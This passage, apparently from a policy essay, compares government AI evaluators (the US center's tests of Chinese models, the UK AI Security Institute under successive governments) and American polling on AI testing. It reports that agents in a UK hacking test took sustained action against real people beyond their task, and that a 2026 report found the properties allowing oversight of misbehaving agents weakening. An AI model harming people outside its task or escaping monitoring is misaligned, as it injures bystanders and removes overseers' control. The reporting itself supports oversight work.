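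Politicians mostly repeated the political version of the findings. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped they would bring "more bipartisan support" for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Divyansh Kaushik, who had defended Paul Christiano's qualifications in 2024 and now worked for a consulting firm, compared the threat to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei "on steroids". An evaluator without legal powers can hope for this kind of influence, and suspicion of Chinese technology is one of the few positions both parties share.

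### The charge of a "hit piece"

Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford discloses that he develops open models, including some without safeguards. Some of his complaints are inaccurate. He wrote that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but the test included the open model gpt-oss. He also wrote that CAISI gave no method for its cost comparison, but it explained how it had paired DeepSeek V3.1 with a smaller US model of similar ability.

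He was right that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. He also objected that the center counted downloads of the models while warning about national security, even though a model run on a user's own machine sends nothing to China. Data theft is a danger of DeepSeek's own app and online service. But CAISI's main security findings were about hijacking and jailbreaks, and the models have those weaknesses wherever they run.

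Hartford also objects that CAISI tested models for Chinese government narratives but had no equivalent test for American ones. This objection is harder to answer. The Action Plan had asked for the test of Chinese narratives, so the omission reflects the administration's priorities more than the evaluators' judgment. But even if the staff run it carefully, a test that only one side's models can fail badly will produce a predictable headline.

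The choice of Chinese models is easier to defend. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000% since January, and the government ought to know how easily a criminal could misuse them. CAISI can also test downloadable models without anyone's permission and owes their makers no confidentiality, whereas its tests of unreleased American models depend on agreements with the companies. This difference would lead CAISI to publish more about foreign models even under a neutral secretary. Whatever the reason, people read detailed accounts of what was wrong with Chinese models and far less about the American models they were more likely to use.

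### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The later evaluations did not favor American models wherever possible, as would be expected if officials were bending the results. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, the center called the model, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable yet from China, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, and that few people had downloaded it. The release contained no statement from Lutnick.

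NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on May 1, had no political statement either. CAISI concluded that the new model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI gives each model a single ability score using a method from school testing, which treats the model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), the same kind of curve that Carpenter and Lewis used for an agency's chance of closure. CAISI estimates the abilities together from all the results and converts them to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

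DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

These numbers depend on which tests CAISI included and how it weighted them. It gave five subjects equal weight, so one benchmark of abstract reasoning counted as much as three mathematics contests together. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three contests and on one of the two science benchmarks. It fell well behind on abstract reasoning, on hacking (where CAISI estimated its score from a sample of the tasks) and on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built. A different but defensible weighting would have given a shorter lag.

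Hartford had called private benchmarks "advocacy research" because outsiders cannot check them. Private benchmarks also have an advantage, since a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. If some training data had contained the public questions, one would expect a gap between public and private scores. CAISI took two precautions that outsiders can assess. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

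The best evidence of the staff's independence is that they published a price comparison favorable to DeepSeek, which an evaluator that existed to sell American AI would have left out. In September 2025, one of the main findings was that "DeepSeek models cost more," and Lutnick's department promoted it. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%.

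In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was probably the world's most capable model with downloadable weights. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but it answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did.

Two weeks later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of Moonshot's model. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Britain had no stake in Trump's Action Plan, so its involvement gave skeptical Americans some reason to believe the results.

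Lutnick's framing of the first evaluation may still have reduced trust in the center somewhat. He put Trump's name in the first sentence of his statement. In the citrus experiment, a similar cue lowered Democrats' trust. One reader of Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) commented that he would take the results with "a pinch of salt" because of the administration's control over government departments and their data. He did not criticize the benchmarks, but he wanted CAISI to test DeepSeek's newest model.

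## 2023 to 2026: the British institute under governments of two parties

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour won the general election eight months later. The institute was young and had no founding law, and a different party now controlled the whole government. Lewis found this to be about the most dangerous combination for an American agency. Labour kept the institute, and in December 2026 it was still testing leading American models before release and publishing what it learned.

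| Prime minister | Name | Parent department | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak (Conservative), to July 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Science, Innovation and Technology | Founding, first tests |
| Starmer (Labour), to July 2026 | AI Security Institute from February 2025 | Same | Bias dropped, more work on crime |
| Burnham (Labour), from July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Move to the center of government |

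### The renaming

In opposition, Labour complained that Britain's AI arrangements were too weak. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The law firm CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024) explains that Britain had no AI-specific legislation and no new AI regulator at the time. Ministers later said they would also make the institute an independent body, but by December 2026 Parliament had passed no such law.

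On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its early test of career advice to richer and poorer teenagers would have fallen outside this remit. Vice President Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris three days before, so the new name could easily look like a gesture toward Washington, though the timing alone doesn't prove it was one.

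The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, objected when the government's institute dropped bias from its agenda. Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change. That was mostly true of the tests for dangerous abilities, but not of bias, which the original agenda had included.

The AI Security Institute has kept working on some subjects that stretch the meaning of "security". It says its first Frontier AI Trends Report covered AI's influence on people. Its list of publications includes a June 2026 benchmark that tests, in five languages, whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask.

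A second complaint was that the government was too close to the AI companies. On the day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute, which tested Anthropic's models, was part of the department that wanted the company's help. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Gavin Freeguard, a former program director at the Institute for Government, later listed being beholden to American technology companies and AI hype among that department's failings.

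### Money, staff and a place near the prime minister

The Associated Press comparison with the US center's $10 million implies that the British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than private companies.

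The institute's leaders have worked for prime ministers of both parties. Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors, was Sunak's AI adviser. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

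This continuity helps explain why neither party treats the institute as the other's project. But it does not make the institute independent, since Leung, who was in charge of the technical work, also advised the politician who might have to act on it. In the United States, the party out of power would probably accuse an evaluator with that arrangement of partisanship.

In his first week, Burnham brought the institute closer still by moving it to the Cabinet Office. He also abolished its parent department, which Sunak had created three years earlier. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) shows that responsibility for AI strategy and for the public sector's adoption of AI moved there too. The institute therefore still sits in a department that is trying to increase the government's use of the technology the institute tests.

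Ball reports worries that the reorganization scattered AI policy across so many departments that nobody would be able to control it. It was unclear how much of that policy the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee day to day. The move probably gave the institute more influence and more exposure. Officials near a prime minister are listened to, but a successor may see them as part of the old team.

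### A testing accident and seventeen days without access

The institute published steadily through 2026, while the US center stopped releasing its reports. The institute's first trends report, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests and made no policy recommendations. Testers had broken the safeguards of every system they tried, though the time they needed to find a general method of doing so had grown from minutes to several hours from one generation of models to the next.

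In August 2026 the institute reported that during one of its own hacking tests, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The testers had given the agents internet access to imitate what a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring, and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

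By Carpenter and Lewis's account, a failure like this should endanger a young agency, but the Commons business committee still called the institute's work invaluable that autumn. The institute may have benefited from reporting the accident itself, though several other organizations had similar accidents around the same time, which made it harder to single out the British one.

A more serious threat came from abroad in September, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers. According to Stan, the stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Kelly reported that Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model.

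Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that on October 12 Narayan confirmed the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. No British party had caused the interruption. A British law might oblige companies to hand over models before selling them in Britain, but it could not have fully prevented the interruption, because Washington could still tell companies not to hand them over.

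The institute published its next major report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), on December 2. The researchers used tests of unreleased models to study whether people can still catch misbehaving AI agents. The report found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The institute had warned in May that oversight of AI was likely to weaken unless someone intervened effectively.

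The report was unwelcome to the companies and to a government that wants to spread AI through public services, but the institute published it. Publication is better evidence of the institute's freedom to report than a ministerial statement would be, although outsiders cannot know what it has withheld.

### What the parties want

Burnham has used the institute's findings more openly than his predecessors did. On November 30, 2026, he read parts of its letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute had told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, that this appeared to be speeding up development, and that nobody knew how far it would go. The same day, he called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime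 Minister's Office 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

The institute may have influenced Burnham less than it appears. The letter had arrived only the day before, and he had come to the committee intending to signal a change on AI. The institute may have persuaded him earlier in private, or it may have given him an authoritative source for a position he already held.

Labour is divided over what should follow. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government is struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan has said that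 ministers will "legislate wherever necessary", and they are considering reporting rules for serious AI incidents and near misses.

The Conservatives put more weight on attracting companies. Their leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned in July 2026 that AI firms would not come to Britain if it overregulated (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). She also blamed energy costs and the capital markets. A Conservative can hold these views without opposing the institute, which their party founded and which is not a regulator.

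Among the smaller parties, the Liberal Democrats promised an economy-wide regulatory framework for AI in 2024, and the Greens wanted a precautionary approach. These election promises predate the latest advances in AI, and neither amounts to a policy on the institute. Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, is the hardest to predict. It has never governed nationally and has no reputation as the institute's founder to protect.

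Politicians therefore argue mostly about regulation and less about the institute, though that may change. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave the institute power to delay a model's release, Badenoch's warning about overregulation would apply to it.

### What British voters think

Polls provide only limited evidence of how voters view the institute. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports a 2026 poll that found a party difference in AI use, but using a chatbot is weak evidence of whether someone wants the government to test it.

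The AI chapter of British Social Attitudes, NatCen's long-running survey of public opinion, reviews earlier findings that political ideology shapes support for AI regulation more than self-interest does (NatCen, 2025). American studies suggest that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose regulatory oversight. If British conservatives think similarly, they might approve of an evaluator that warns about dangers without regulating anyone, but this is a guess, since the findings concern regulation rather than testing.

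*UK Compass*, an analysis of AI and British voters from a little-known publisher, found that 74% of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 57% were concerned about its effect on personal freedom. It also found that voters leaving Labour tended to go to the Greens if they still trusted the state to act, and to Reform if they did not. If this is right, British voters could agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether a government body can do anything about it.

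None of these findings measures a party gap in views on independent testing. The common claim that AI divides British parties less than American ones is plausible for politicians but unproven for voters.

### Why Britain has differed so far

The British institute and the American center both survived a change of governing party, but their new governments treated them differently. Labour did not accuse the Conservatives of using safety as a cover for censorship, and the institute kept publishing. Labour did rename the institute and drop bias from its scope, four months before the Trump administration made a similar change to the American center. Since two governments with very different politics made much the same change, neither the new name nor the narrower scope is good evidence of partisanship on its own.

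The direction of the handover probably matters most. Labour inherited the institute from a party to its right and wanted stronger rules than that party did, so it had little reason to attack the institute. The Conservatives had founded it and could hardly call it a left-wing invention. In the United States, a Democratic administration founded the evaluator, and a party hostile to regulation inherited it. In the worked example from Carpenter and Lewis's American model, an agency likewise had better odds of survival when Democrats took over from Republicans than when Republicans took over from Democrats. The worse odds were still close to 50%, so the survival of one British institute is not very surprising.

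Britain's permanent civil service gives the institute some protection when the government changes. Ministers bring a few political advisers with them, but most officials stay. American presidents appoint the people who run agencies, and the US institute's many probationary employees were easy to dismiss in 2025. The permanent civil service explains the continuity of the British institute's staff better than that of its leadership, since de Zoete and Leung both advised prime ministers. They lasted because Labour was content to use people who had worked under the Conservatives.

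A larger budget also helps because it pays for more researchers, who can give companies useful results and so a reason to keep cooperating. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. But the budget did not prevent the 17 days without access, and it may be as much a result of support from both parties as a cause of it, since governments give more money to bodies they already value.

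Neither body has its own statute, so that cannot be the explanation, and by Lewis's reasoning a statute would protect a British body less anyway. The institute's security depends more on what politicians choose to do than on any limits on what they can do.

Comparing two countries cannot show which of these differences mattered, because all of them were present at once. The two cases are also not independent. The British institute mainly tests American models, so it can suffer from decisions in Washington even when every party in Westminster supports it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in 10 other countries, and changes of government there would allow better comparisons than another calm year in Britain.

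The institute has also never worked under a government that doubted the need for it. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. A Conservative government would inherit a body its own party created. If Reform won, it would take over an institute created by another party and moved by Labour into the prime minister's part of the state.

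## 2023 to mid-2026: what Americans say about government testing of AI

Americans of both parties want someone to test powerful AI models before companies release them. They are less sure that the government should do it, and their confidence in the government depends heavily on who is president. Polls often don't separate these three questions. A Democrat who wants strict testing but distrusts the Trump administration could support "safety testing" in one poll and oppose "government testing" in the next without changing their mind.

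### Should anyone test AI models?

In 2025 Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% chose the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, while 9% chose speed. Gallup's partner on the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a nonprofit that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want this answer. But Gallup did not specify which rules, and some people may have been thinking of stolen passwords rather than dangerous models.

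In a self-funded survey on June 18 and 19, 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether AI companies should have to let independent, third-party evaluators review their most powerful systems before deployment. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans said yes, and that 90% and 88%, respectively, wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

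These figures probably overstate how many people have a firm opinion. Overall, 89% supported independent review and 11% opposed it, leaving nobody undecided. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that TIME describes as advocating "a more cautious path" in AI development, did allow people to say they were unsure. On June 10 and 11, 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters about a bill that would require companies to test their most powerful systems before release, and gave an argument for each side. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 71% supported the bill, 13% opposed it and 16% were not sure. Support was 72% in both parties. The two polls found nearly the same level of opposition, and the 16% who were not sure account for most of the difference in support.

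Republicans and Democrats differ less over regulating AI than over regulating business in general, according to a survey of 2,257 likely voters conducted on November 24 and 25, 2025, by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. In its *National AI Toplines* (2025), 25% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats worried more that the government would regulate business too little than too much. For AI, the figures were 62% and 71%, so the party gap was 9 points rather than 40. The survey also found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans thought developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models.

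Democrats and Republicans differ more when asked to judge what the government has done so far. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 1,320 in June and July, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Most respondents took part in both surveys. The share answering "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The overall rise, from 65% to 68%, could be due to chance. Some Democrats may have been criticizing the Trump administration as much as asking for rules, which would help explain the party gap of more than 20 points.

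Other polls fall in between. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favored strict regulation, but that party made no significant difference once they accounted for people's other characteristics. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm from May 15 to 18, 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a clearer party difference in an April 2026 survey that asked voters to choose between strict rules and competing with China, although a majority still chose the rules.

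### Should the government do the testing?

Gallup also asked who should test AI systems before release and let people choose more than one answer. Independent experts were chosen by 72%, the government by 48% and the companies themselves by 37%. The 89% support that Verasight found was also for independent reviewers. A government evaluator is independent of the companies it tests but not of politicians, so support for independent testing does not necessarily extend to it.

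When a pollster proposes government testing and explains it, however, most people agree. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people background information and arguments on both sides before asking for their opinion. It surveyed 1,202 adults this way between July 30 and August 7, 2025. In the results, published as *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted the government to test AI programs before they came into use, and 82% and 78% supported government audits. Total support had barely changed since 2024, even though the presidency had changed hands.

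The White House published its AI Action Plan, which warned against regulation, a week before the Maryland survey began. Republicans supported testing at least as much as Democrats did. Most of them had probably not read the plan, and the survey's briefing may have influenced them more than anything they had heard in the news. The method measures what people think after considering the arguments, so it provides little evidence of how they would react if a politician attacked a testing body they knew nothing about.

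In Verasight's survey, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans also supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. If the government and a company disagreed about safety, 49% of respondents would generally give the government the final say, about 15% would give it to the company, and 35% were not sure. Support for the government was nearly identical among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%).

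Republicans gave similar answers in a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that lobbied for the US center. Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10 for ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). It found that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, while 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies. And 81% would let the government delay a release if national security experts found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Majorities of both parties would therefore give the government more power over AI releases than the US center has ever had.

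### Do people trust this government to do it?

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked Americans in 2024 and again from February 17 to 23, 2026 how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively. It also asked how much confidence they had in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The table, from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), gives the percentage with little or no confidence. Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

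| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% | Republicans 16 points higher |
| The US government to regulate AI | 2026 | 61% | 74% | Democrats 13 points higher |
| US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | Republicans 1 point higher |
| US companies to use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% | Democrats 12 points higher |

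The gap between the parties in distrust of government reversed, going from 16 points to 13 points the other way, a swing of 29 points. Democrats shifted by 20 points and Republicans by 9. Overall distrust rose only 5 points, from 62% to 67%, so the figure for the whole public doesn't show most of this change.

On companies, the swing was 1 + 12 = 13 points. If it reflects a general change in how Republicans and Democrats feel about AI, subtracting it leaves about 16 points that are specific to the government. This estimate is rough because several AI company leaders had moved closer to Trump by then, so part of the swing on companies may be a reaction to the president. Also, Pew asked about regulating AI, which is not the US center's job. Someone who doubts that the government can write good rules might still trust its scientists to run a test.

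The reversal had already happened by March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office and before the AI Safety Institute was renamed. That month, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted it a lot or some. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Democrats evidently had not lost faith in regulation itself, since more of them trusted the EU than the United States to regulate AI.

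Different levels of worry about AI do not explain the difference either. In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 adults and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been more worried in 2023, but concern had since fallen 9 points among Republicans and risen 5 points among Democrats. The two groups still differed by 18 points on whether they trusted the United States to deal with AI.

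*Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily tracking study, found a similar change in attitudes toward the technology. Average Republican support for developing AI moved above Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Trump had not yet taken office, so respondents could not have been reacting to his second administration's AI policies. The study suggests, as a hypothesis for further research, that people's support for powerful new technologies may depend on how much power their party has in Washington.

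Trust in government on AI seems to have moved with the presidency, as it did for several better-known agencies, while support for testing stayed where it was. Together with Pew's results, this fits neither of the two causal stories in its simplest form, because voters did not divide over testing and push politicians to attack the evaluator, and opinion shifted without politicians attacking it first.

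### How the parties see AI companies

People's opinions of AI companies matter because the main alternative to government testing is for companies to test their own models. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score in the annual Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The gap also widened in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. Among Republicans, 44% said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

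Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of only 1 point despite its public dispute with the Trump administration. The Washington Times (2026) notes that this was the company's first time in the poll, so there is no earlier score for comparison. The dispute may have changed Republicans' opinion of Anthropic, or many of them may not have known about it.

### The same poll with the parties in a different order

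AIPI's June 2026 survey asked about government involvement in testing in several ways. These results come from the same 1,007 likely voters:

| What people supported or preferred | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts testing models for national security risks, as they now do | 56% | 65% |
| A formal safety review that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% |
| Required rather than voluntary government review | 70% | 62% |
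| A government focus on safety review rather than on helping companies develop AI quickly | 74% | 62% |
| A formal review similar to that for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats when the question described what the federal government was already doing under Trump, and less supportive when it asked people to choose between more oversight and less. A newspaper could therefore use the first row to report that Republicans favor AI testing more than Democrats do, or the last row to report the opposite.

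The survey included about 350 people from each party. Its published margin of error implies that a difference between the parties needs to be around 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The Republican lead of 9 points in the first row could therefore be due to chance. But Democrats lead by 12 points in the fourth row, and chance is a much less likely explanation for a 21-point swing between two questions in the same survey.

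AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) attributes the Republican leads to subject matter, because Republicans scored higher on questions about security and competition. They were also more supportive of export controls (72% to 61%) and of cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%). Subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because the safety review that Democrats preferred in the fourth row would check for cyberattacks and for biological and nuclear weapons, the same dangers that the government testing in the first row covers. A Democrat who wants the government to test for these dangers but dislikes who is currently in charge of the testing would answer both questions this way.

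### Whom people would trust instead

Many people who want oversight of AI have no particular overseer in mind. In March and April 2025, RAND surveyed 2,000 adults, and 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher out of 10. RAND also asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the most common answer was "none of the above", followed by partnerships between several countries or between government and business. The US government and private companies each had moderate support.

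Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but some people may have chosen it because they trusted nobody on the list. The question is also an imperfect guide to views on testing, since a person could want a partnership to run a powerful AI system and a government laboratory to inspect it. People who worried more about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private companies, which suggests that the US center's recent focus on Chinese models may appeal to some of the public.

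Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025. The survey found that 71% wanted the government involved in the development and regulation of AI (79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans). But only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts, 20% for international bodies, 19% for state and local government, and 15% for AI companies.

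More than three times as many people wanted government involved as trusted the federal government's decisions. People can want an outside evaluator because they distrust AI developers, even if they don't much like any of the evaluators available. Support for government testing in general is therefore a poor measure of legitimacy, which requires people to believe that the evaluator judges fairly.

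Verasight asked people about an actual dispute between the US government and Anthropic over a model's safety. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), it reports that 30% trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Verasight's headline result, that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic, is accurate for the minority who had a view.

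### What happens when a question names a politician

Verasight's survey also included a split-ballot experiment on a different AI policy, a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Verasight told a random half of the sample that the plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont. Naming him cut Republican support from 59% to 48%, and support among all adults from 69% to 64%.

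If Republicans were about a third of the sample, the margin of error on that 11-point drop would be close to 10 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 11 points. Nearly half of Republicans still supported a socialist senator's plan for public ownership of half the AI industry, so the cue changed only a minority of opinions. Support for testing might depend less on who proposes it, because testing is less radical than public ownership, or it might depend more, because few people have thought about testing.

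In its poll, ARI told Republicans that President Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release, and 77% supported the plan. A month later, AIPI asked about government testing without mentioning Trump, and 65% of Republicans were in favor. Trump's name may not explain the 12-point difference, because AIPI's question included an argument against testing and ARI's did not. ARI also had no comparison group that read its question without his name, so the effect of the name is unknown.

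In another ARI question, respondents chose between the conflicting views of two members of Trump's circle. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had said "we've got to let the private sector cook," while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised to make sure that things "stay safe." Republicans sided with Bessent by 71% to 12%. The wording favored Bessent, since few people would object to staying safe. Still, Republican voters had heard, or could have heard, support for oversight from leaders they trusted, which may help explain why they had not turned against it.

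Surveys that name politicians without random assignment find much bigger party gaps. In its first 2026 survey wave, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In the same survey, the gap was 24 points on whether the government had done too little about AI, a question that didn't ask people to compare Trump and Harris.

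Demand Progress found something similar on whether states should be able to make their own AI laws. When its question mentioned neither party, 41% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats said states should not, a gap of 11 points. A later question described Republicans insisting on a ban on state AI laws in the annual defense bill and asked what Democrats should do. Sixty percent of Republicans and 15% of Democrats wanted Democrats to pass the bill, a gap of 45 points. The second question also put military funding at stake, so the party labels cannot explain the whole increase.

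Academic experiments have tested how messages about AI affect public opinion on regulating it. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied the content and source of messages about AI, which covered racial bias, jobs and the social effects of language models. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about such uses by Republicans, then measured their support for regulating AI or halting its development. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found in a study of 2,142 people that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating AI. Opinions on AI regulation can therefore shift without any mention of testing or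 safety. But none of these experiments tested whether a president's name changes trust in an AI evaluator, as the citrus experiment did for the Environmental Protection Agency.

There are signs that party lines could harden. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. It found that beliefs about whether AI will replace workers or help them already align with people's politics, and that these beliefs predict which policies they support. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked at politicians instead, surveying 129 state legislators and following AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four possible triggers for partisan division:

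- competing definitions of the problem
- the choice of policy tools
- which groups take part in the debate
- which area of policy the issue ends up in

An evaluator could trigger the first of these by what it chooses to test, but so far there is little sign that such choices divide the public.

### Who paid for the polls

Many of the most detailed surveys come from organizations that want more oversight of AI. AIPI, ARI and Demand Progress campaign on the issue. Anthropic supports mandatory independent testing of advanced models and is one of the companies whose models the US center tests. These sponsors choose which questions to ask and which answers to put in headlines.

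Their influence is easiest to see in the wording of the questions. One AIPI item asked people whether they agreed or disagreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. 84% agreed, but someone who doubted the risk and still wanted Congress to be careful had no good way to answer. ARI gave Republicans three choices: the government should require a safety review like the one for new medicines, the government must approve AI systems before release, or "neither", which 9% picked. People who wanted only voluntary testing had to pick "neither" or an option with more regulation than they wanted.

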